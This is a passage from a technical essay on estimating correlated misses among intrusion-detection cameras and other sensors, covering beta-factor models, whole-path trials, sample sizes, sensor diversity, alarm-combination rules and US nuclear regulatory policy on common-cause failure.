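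They also let one component belong to several groups, each with its own β. Their case study is a reactor shutdown system with eight identical processors, two in each of four divisions, and each division has its own sensors. The checklist gives β = 0.429 for a failure of all eight and 0.568 for a failure of both processors in a division. The remaining 0.3 percent of software failures are independent. With β = 0.429, all three cameras in the example would miss the same 4.3 percent of intruders.

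These numbers rest on expert judgement, and the case study gives a reason for caution about them. The method treats 43 percent of software failures as independent in a second set of processors, which run identical software on identical inputs. It is hard to see how identical programs with identical inputs could fail separately so often. The method assigns fewer independent failures to the processors with more varied inputs, because they belong to two groups and it adds the two values of β. The approach is a reasonable way to record an engineer's opinion that most software failures are shared. Idaho National Laboratory has since built common-cause modelling into a web application for digital systems, which Wang, Shorthill and colleagues describe in *A Web-Based Tool for Quantitative Risk Assessment of Digital I&C Systems*.

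### Conditioning on shared states

If the assessor can name the shared cause, they can model it separately instead of including it in β. Rausand and Lundteigen recommend modelling causes such as power failures individually where data allow, and using β for the rest. Ma and colleagues similarly say that analysts should model the dependency explicitly when one digital failure affects many components.

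The assessor lists the states that all the cameras share, such as a working or failed server, a good or bad software version, and clear or foggy weather. They run EASI for each state and average the results, weighted by how often each state occurs. An earlier calculation for a bad update used this method.

Sandia's *Comparison of Two Methods to Quantify Cyber and Physical Security Effectiveness* (Gordon and Wyss, 2005) shows what goes wrong if the averaging comes first. It applies EASI to an invented site with three layers of protection, some of which depend on a computer network. One method multiplies the detection probability of each network-dependent element by the probability that the network stays secure, then runs EASI once with the reduced values. The other runs EASI with all the dependent elements disabled together, and only afterwards factors in the probability that the network stays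 secure.

Gordon and Wyss preferred the joint method because it shows what else the site loses when it loses the network, and which elements matter most. It also keeps the intact-network case separate, so the analyst can see which case is weakest and when that changes. Scaling each element separately gives one blended figure, which was sometimes higher and sometimes lower than the joint result.

They did not discuss correlation, but the same example written for cameras shows why it matters. Suppose one server analyses the video from all three cameras and has failed unnoticed 2 percent of the time. Scaling each camera separately lowers its detection probability from 0.9 to 0.882, and multiplying the three miss probabilities gives

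$$0.118^3 \approx 0.0016.$$

Treating the server as a shared state gives

$$0.98 \times 0.1^3 + 0.02 \times 1 \approx 0.021,$$

which is 13 times as high. The separate scaling amounts to giving each camera its own server. The joint method also tells the assessor that the probability of interruption is zero while the server is down, a fact that disappears from the blended figure.

If the assessor models a cause as a state, they must remove it from β, or they will count it twice. Conditioning on the listed states removes only the dependence those states explain, so the assessor still needs a β or ρ for the dependence that remains within each state.

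### Whole-path trials

The direct way to measure dependence is to send one tester past every camera on the path and record all the outcomes together. The tester has to continue to the end even after the first alarm, because stopping there would leave the later cameras untested.

Suppose two cameras each miss 50 of 500 staged intrusions, and both miss in 18 of them. The joint miss rate is 0.036, and the estimated correlation is

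$$\hat\rho = \frac{0.036 - 0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.9} \approx 0.29.$$

If the misses were independent, the two cameras would have missed about five of the same intrusions. Separate tests would also have found 50 misses at each camera, but each intrusion would have been tested at only one camera, so the results would be consistent with any number of joint misses from 0 to 50.

The same trials provide the inputs for the rewritten EASI formula. The assessor enters the shares of testers who passed the first camera, the first two, and all three undetected, and does not have to choose a model of dependence.

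Records should also include the person, clothing, weather and time. Most of what makes a tester easy or hard to detect stays the same across 20 walks on one night, so those walks provide less evidence than 20 independent walks would. Varying the testers and nights is more informative than adding walks.

### How many trials it takes

Suppose the trials show a correlation of exactly zero. The true value could still be higher, and the question is by how much. For $N$ independent trials of uncorrelated sensors, the estimate varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly $\pm 1.96/\sqrt{N}$. To keep ρ below a limit $L$, the assessor needs $1.96/\sqrt{N} \le L$, or

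$$N \ge \left(\frac{1.96}{L}\right)^2.$$

This comes to about 384 trials for a limit of 0.1 and about 38,000 for a limit of 0.01.

The approximation is poor when misses are rare, because only joint misses provide much information about dependence. With $p = 0.1$, 384 trials should produce about four joint misses if the cameras are independent and about seven if ρ is 0.1. But four or fewer would still occur about one time in seven at ρ = 0.1, so that result is much weaker evidence than a 95 percent interval suggests. If each camera misses only one intruder in a hundred, the trials are almost useless, because even at ρ = 0.1 they would produce no joint misses about two times in three. The site would need about 2,700 trials to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

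Gottschalk and colleagues asked whether measuring correlation could save self-driving car developers from testing a whole system directly. If two subsystems each fail with probability $p$, showing that ρ is low enough to justify multiplying, which means no larger than about $p$, takes about

$$N \approx \frac{2.706}{p^2}$$

trials, even if the observed correlation is zero. (They write the formula for a two-sided interval, but 2.706 is the one-sided 5 percent value. The two-sided value is 3.84.) Testing the two subsystems as one system, and seeing no joint failure, takes about $3/p^2$ trials to show at 95 percent confidence that they fail together no more often than $p^2$. So there is almost no saving.

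For two cameras with $p = 0.1$, it takes 271 trials to show that the correlation ρ is at most 0.1, and 300 to test the pair directly. The direct test limits the joint miss rate to 0.01, while the limit on ρ allows a rate of up to 0.019. An assessor with the budget for whole-path trials should therefore estimate the chance that all the cameras miss, and treat ρ as a by-product.

In the car calculation, the amount of test data needed depends heavily on the assumption that the subsystems are independent. In the most favourable case Gottschalk and colleagues considered, direct testing needed 1.5 trillion labelled video frames. Two independent subsystems would reduce this to 52 million, but a correlation of only 0.01 between them would raise it to 37 billion.

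Disproving independence takes far fewer trials than demonstrating it. In 200 whole-path trials, all three cameras would miss the same intrusion 0.2 times on average if they were independent, and about four times under the beta distribution with ρ = 0.3. The probability of two or more such misses would be less than 2 percent in the first case and about 90 percent in the second. A site can therefore discover strong dependence in a few weeks of testing, even if it could never run enough trials to show that dependence is absent.

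### Trials are not intrusions

The testers are employees or contractors who walk past the cameras on days that suit the test team. Real intruders are few and choose their own time. The correlation ρ depends on the mix of easy and hard conditions, so its value in the trials can differ greatly from its value in a real intrusion.

In the earlier example with three kinds of conditions, a test team that stayed indoors whenever conditions were hard would find that each camera misses 4.4 percent of intruders instead of 10 percent, with a correlation of 0.05 instead of 0.33. The cameras would look better and more independent than they are, and more trials of the same kind would only make the team more confident in the wrong estimates.

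The remedy is to stage trials in every condition that matters and report the joint miss rate for each. The assessor can then combine the rates with whatever weights seem right. Weighting by how often each condition occurs may be wrong, because an intruder may not pick the day at random. The assessor should therefore report the worst condition as well as the average, as with a bad software update. The trials will still leave out conditions and people that nobody thought to include, and the bound is the only safe figure for those.

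### The risk of false precision

A sceptic might prefer simple multiplication to a made-up β, and the objection has some force. A checklist can produce a value like 0.429, whose three digits suggest a measurement even though the value comes from a series of opinions. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) notes that even for ordinary components, analysts usually have plenty of data on single failures but very little on joint ones.

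But multiplying the miss probabilities also sets β by judgement. It assumes that β is exactly zero, with no stated uncertainty, and zero is among the least plausible values for cameras running one model. A range that reflects the assessor's uncertainty is more informative. If an assessor believes β is between 0.1 and 0.6, all three cameras miss between 1.1 and 6 percent of intruders. That range is wide, but even its lower end is more than ten times the product of the miss probabilities.

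Often the assessor can also work backwards from the requirement, as in the earlier example of a fence sensor and a buried cable. If the site can tolerate all three cameras missing the same 2 percent of intruders, β must be no higher than about 0.2. The assessor then only has to judge whether more than about a fifth of one camera's misses are likely to recur at both other cameras, and 200 whole-path trials would give some evidence of this.

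## What diversity buys and what it costs

If trials show that too many intruders get past every camera, a site can make its sensors less alike. Engineers call this deliberate difference between redundant components diversity. The site then has to buy, test and maintain a second kind of sensor, which will raise false alarms of its own. It might instead spend the same money on one better detector for every camera.

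### What each kind of difference removes

A site can add another model, a model trained on other images, another supplier's product, a sensor that works on another physical principle, or people on patrol. Each removes some of the causes that make sensors miss the same intruder and leaves others in place:

| Addition | Shared causes it removes | Shared causes it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Another model on the same video | Weaknesses peculiar to the first model | Fog, darkness, a dirty lens, the video server |
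| A model trained on other images | Gaps and wrong labels in the first set of images | Everything wrong with the picture |
| Another supplier's detector | The first supplier's updates and tools | Public training images, licensed models, the picture |
| Another sensing principle | The picture, the model, the training images | Power, network, operator, some weather |
| Human patrols | The model and the video system | Fog and darkness |

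Running a second model on the same video helps little in fog, because both models receive the same grey picture. An intruder whom the camera misses may still set off a microwave sensor beside it, or a buried cable that responds when a person disturbs the electromagnetic field around it, because neither needs a clear view.

Adding a different type of sensor doesn't eliminate weather problems altogether. Wind can cause false alarms in both a camera and a buried seismic sensor, because it moves branches in front of the camera and, as the IAEA notes, shakes the ground through trees, poles and fences. Seismic sensors also tend to lose sensitivity in frozen soil, so the agency suggests adjusting them by season.

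The clearest benefit of a second supplier is a separate release schedule, so one bad update reaches only part of the site. Adding a different kind of check may do more to make failures independent than adding a different company. Ghanem argues that a program that tests software by fixed rules does not share a learned checker's blind spots, at least for the faults the rules cover. A microwave sensor with a simple threshold has a similar advantage when used alongside a learned detector.

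Patrols share no software with the cameras, but they are seldom nearby when an intrusion happens. If guards have a stretch of fence in view for five minutes of every hour, at random times, they can see at most about one in 12 brief intrusions there. A guard who watches the video instead is always present but may be less independent. Ghanem points out that people who read a machine's verdict before forming their own view are no longer an independent check. A guard who knows that the software has raised no alarm may look less carefully.

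The earlier example with easy, middling and hard conditions shows how much a different sensing principle can add. Each camera misses 10 percent of intruders overall but 60 percent in hard conditions, and two such cameras both miss 4.0 percent. If the second device is instead a buried sensor that misses 10 percent in all conditions, both devices miss only 1.0 percent. The buried sensor would still be a better addition than a second camera if it missed any share below about 40 percent, as long as that share was the same in all conditions.

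The IAEA's design advice also favours diversity. It defines defence in depth as a series of measures that an intruder has to defeat one after another, ideally with different tactics. It also recommends complementary sensors with overlapping coverage, based on different technologies, so that one method cannot defeat several of them. This advice is qualitative, so an assessor can't use it to work out how much credit to give a particular pair of sensors.

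### Any alarm, or two that agree

The benefit of a second detector also depends on how the site combines the alarms. If either detector can alert the operator, an intruder has to get past both, but the operator gets false alarms from both. If both detectors must agree, most false alarms disappear, but an intruder needs to get past only one.

Suppose each detector misses 10 percent of intruders and raises a false alarm in one minute out of a hundred, or about 14 times a day. The table gives the results for independent detectors and for a correlation of 0.3, applied to both the misses and the false alarms:

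| Rule | Misses, if independent | Misses, ρ = 0.3 | False alarms a day, if independent | False alarms a day, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 10% | 10% | 14 | 14 |
| Either may raise the alarm | 1% | 3.7% | 29 | 24 |
| Both must agree | 19% | 16.3% | 0.14 | 4.4 |

Under either rule, correlation makes the pair behave more like a single detector. If either detector can raise the alarm, correlation nearly quadruples the misses. If both must agree, it slightly reduces the misses but raises false alarms from one a week to more than four a day, which defeats much of the rule's purpose. In practice, misses and false alarms can be correlated to different degrees, so a site has to measure both correlations.

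The IAEA describes sensors that combine two technologies in one housing, such as passive infrared and microwave, and raise an alarm only when both react. Because few things set off both by accident, the installer can make each one more sensitive. For example, greater sensitivity might cut each detector's misses to 4 percent but cause false alarms in 5 of every 100 minutes. If the two detectors' errors are independent, the pair misses 7.8 percent of intruders and raises 3.6 false alarms a day, both lower than for a single detector at its original sensitivity. If their false alarms have a correlation of 0.3, the pair raises 24 a day. Two copies of one vision model that react to the same swaying branch would therefore be a poor choice here.

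Sensors with opposite weaknesses are a poor choice when an alarm requires both to detect the intruder. A microwave sensor is best at detecting movement towards or away from it, and an infrared sensor is best at detecting movement across its view. When the two share a housing, movement that one detects easily may be hard for the other to detect. The IAEA says that separate sensors, mounted at right angles with overlapping coverage, detect intruders more reliably than the combined unit.

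### The operator at the end of the line

In the "either" case above, correlated detectors produce nearly 9,000 false alarms a year, and the operator may go years without a real intruder and can easily come to expect every alarm to be false. Since detection includes the operator's assessment, an ignored alarm is a detection failure, just like a missed intruder.

The two correlated detectors together sense 96.3 percent of intruders, compared with 90 percent for one. If the extra false alarms lead the operator to dismiss more than about 6.5 percent of real alarms, the pair does worse than one detector with an operator who dismisses none. The operator is also a shared cause of failure, because the same person handles alarms from every sensor on the site.

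A site can use agreement between detectors to rank alarms instead of suppressing those that only one detector raises. In the correlated example, both detectors flag 83.7 percent of intruders and share only 4.4 false alarms a day. The operator can treat double alarms as urgent and still check the single ones, which catch another 12.6 percent of intruders.

Using cameras to check alarms can also bring back the dependence that a second type of sensor was supposed to remove. When a buried sensor raises an alarm in fog, the operator usually looks at the camera picture, sees nothing and may dismiss the alarm. If operators dismiss half of the buried sensor's alarms in hard conditions, the share of intruders who get past both the camera and the buried sensor rises from 1.0 to 3.7 percent, almost as high as with two identical cameras. To keep the benefit of the second sensor, the site needs another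 way to check these alarms, such as sending a guard.

### Common-cause failure in reactor controls

Nuclear regulators have argued for decades about when identical software needs a diverse backup. The US rules for digital systems that protect reactors, such as those that shut a reactor down, show how a regulator handles a shared failure whose probability nobody can calculate.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) traces concern about common-mode failures to 1969, when the agency's predecessor asked reactor manufacturers to check their designs for them. It lists identical copies of software among the features that can make redundant systems fail together. Because traditional analysis can't predict how likely such failures are, applicants have to assume that one happens and work out how the rest of the plant would respond.

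From 1993, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) policy on common-cause failure relied heavily on diversity. The Nuclear Energy Institute, representing the industry, argued in a letter to the NRC, *Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations*, that the policy reflected early-1990s technology and had led to the use of diversity alone. On behalf of NRC staff, Dorman (2022) asked the commissioners in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* to accept risk-based arguments, even for designs with no diverse automatic backup. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards found this approach reasonable, and the commissioners approved it with edits in May 2023.

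The new policy appears in NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* ("I&C" means instrumentation and control). An applicant must show that a common-cause failure is reasonably preventable, that the plant can limit its effects, or that it does not add significantly to risk. A diverse backup is required only if the failure is significant to risk and the applicant has not shown that other measures are adequate. The backup may be automatic or manual and may perform a different function from the failed system. The control room must also have independent, diverse displays and controls for the most important safety functions, unless the applicant proposes an equally safe alternative.

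The 2024 staff guidance sets conditions for an applicant who relies on diversity to rule out a common-cause failure. Each diverse part must be able to perform the safety function alone, and the plant must check each part periodically. The parts may not share power supplies, memory or communications whose failure could defeat the function, or engineering or maintenance tools that could affect them all. Two detection models on one video server would not meet these conditions, even if they came from different suppliers. The guidance also mentions a published method for scoring a system's diversity, but warns that nobody has benchmarked it and that it should not be the only justification.

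Applicants can also rule out a common-cause failure by testing, but only if they test every possible combination and sequence of inputs. This is feasible for very simple devices. No learned detector could qualify this way, because even for a small picture of 640 by 480 pixels in 256 shades of grey, the number of possible images has about 740,000 digits.

The NRC is studying whether a systematic analysis of hazards could substitute for diversity, according to its *Digital Instrumentation and Controls Research*. In November 2026 the agency also sought comments on draft guidance meant to make digital upgrades easier. Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026) reports that the draft removes wording that seemed to bar such upgrades to reactor protection systems.

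A security assessor can borrow the NRC's starting point without its rules by assuming that all the cameras miss the intruder, then asking what else would raise the alarm in time. If nothing would, the site depends entirely on one model. If a buried sensor would still detect 70 percent of intruders early enough, the assessor can use that figure without estimating how correlated the cameras' misses are.

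### The case against a second product

Adding a weaker second model can make a site miss more intruders if it has to keep false alarms from rising. When either model can raise the alarm and the settings stay the same, a second model can't increase misses, but it does increase false alarms. Suppose the operator can handle only 14 false alarms a day, and the first model already produces that many. The site then has to make both models less sensitive, so that the better one misses 13 percent of intruders instead of 10 and the weaker one misses 30 percent. With a correlation of 0.4, close to the estimate for two quite different detectors in the driving simulation, 10.1 percent of intruders get past both models, slightly more than the 10 percent that got past the first model alone.

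Trying to make models differ can also make them less accurate, as it did when networks were trained for independence. In the driving simulation, adding a fifth model to one camera lowered the accuracy of the combined detections.

Every extra product also needs maintenance. If two suppliers each issue ten updates a year, the site has to replay its recorded intrusions and repeat its test walks 20 times instead of ten. It also has two sets of security flaws to correct. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) recommends diversity for self-driving vehicles but tells designers to weigh it against added complexity and more ways for an attacker to get in.

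Combining models can add a new shared weakness. Bloomfield and colleagues gave a radio-controlled car one steering model for corners and another for straights, with a third model to choose between them. The car did significantly better than with one model, but the third model sometimes chose the wrong steering model. A site that switched between a daytime and a night-time detector would similarly depend on the switching mechanism.

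Different supplier names are poor evidence that the products differ, so a buyer who relies on them could accept all these drawbacks and still get two copies of one detector.

### Measuring the difference

These objections are good reasons to test diverse detectors before buying them, but not to keep identical ones, because a site can measure whether a second sensor catches the intruders that the first one misses. Ghanem treats independence as a property of a pair of sensors, so the same sensor may complement one camera well and another badly. He proposes dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the rate that independence predicts. A ratio near 1 is evidence that the two sensors fail independently, regardless of who made them.

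Testing can show that a different type of sensor doesn't compensate for a camera's weaknesses as expected. Bloomfield and colleagues tested a self-driving golf cart that used lidar to watch the area its camera could not see. In the laboratory, they found a case in which the lidar missed an obstacle there or misjudged its distance. Their simulation had not revealed the problem. The IAEA recommends trying out sensors in a test area on the site, in every season, before choosing a system.

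A measurement also goes out of date when either product changes. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that sorted computer connections into harmless ones and attacks, and its accuracy rose from 97.7 to 99 percent. But of about 170,000 test cases, the retrained network misclassified 784 that the old version had classified correctly. They warn that retraining could also remove a camera model's ability to compensate for failures of the lidar beside it, though they did not test this.

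For example, suppose a camera and a buried sensor each miss 10 percent of intruders, and 1 percent get past both. An update cuts the camera's miss rate to 8 percent, but many of the intruders it now misses also get past the buried sensor, so the joint miss rate rises to 3 percent. The ratio of the joint rate to the rate expected if misses were independent goes from 1 to almost 4. The site therefore has to repeat the joint test after each update, ideally during a staged release.

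### One better detector

The strongest rival to a second kind of sensor is a better model on the cameras that the site already has. It needs no new cables and no second supplier, and the improvement applies to every camera at once. The table compares several ways to spend the money, starting from three cameras in the easy, middling and hard conditions used above:

| Change | One camera misses | Intruder passes every sensor |
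|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2.2% |
| A fourth camera with the same model | 10% | 1.3% |
| A better model that halves misses except in hard conditions | 8% | 2.2% |
| A better model that halves misses in all conditions | 5% | 0.28% |
| A buried sensor that misses 30% of intruders in all conditions | 10% | 0.66% |

The better model is either the best purchase in the table or the worst, depending on whether it helps in hard conditions. If it halves each camera's miss probability in all conditions, the chance that all three miss falls by a factor of eight. A buried sensor could match that only if it missed no more than one intruder in eight. But if the model improves only in easy and middling conditions, the joint miss rate hardly changes, because nearly all joint misses happen in hard ones. A buyer can't tell from a supplier's average accuracy figure which of these two models is on offer.

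The factor of eight is also a best case, because it assumes that the cameras miss people independently of one another under any given set of conditions. If they always missed the same people, halving each camera's miss rate would only halve the joint miss rate.

When the failure is outside the model, diversity reduces misses more than a better model does. In the earlier example, where a shared video server has failed unnoticed 2 percent of the time, 2.3 percent of intruders go undetected even with the model that halves misses everywhere. With the buried sensor, 1.2 percent go undetected, provided the sensor doesn't depend on that server. A bad update that reaches every camera has a similar effect.

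A single better detector is the better choice if it catches the people whom all the cameras now miss and if shared equipment and software rarely fail. Adding a sensor that works on a different principle is better if the camera images contain too little information, or if one fault can disable every camera. That sensor must also work in the conditions where the cameras fail, and the operator must be able to check its alarms without using the cameras.

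A site that has run whole-path trials can use the results to help choose between a candidate model and an additional sensor. It can run the model on footage of the intrusions that every camera missed and count how many it catches. If testers ran a trial sensor alongside the cameras, they can count how many of the same intruders it detected. The earlier example of 1,000 staged intrusions had only 19 such cases, so a small difference between the two counts would mean little, but a model that caught two would clearly be a worse purchase than a sensor that caught 15.
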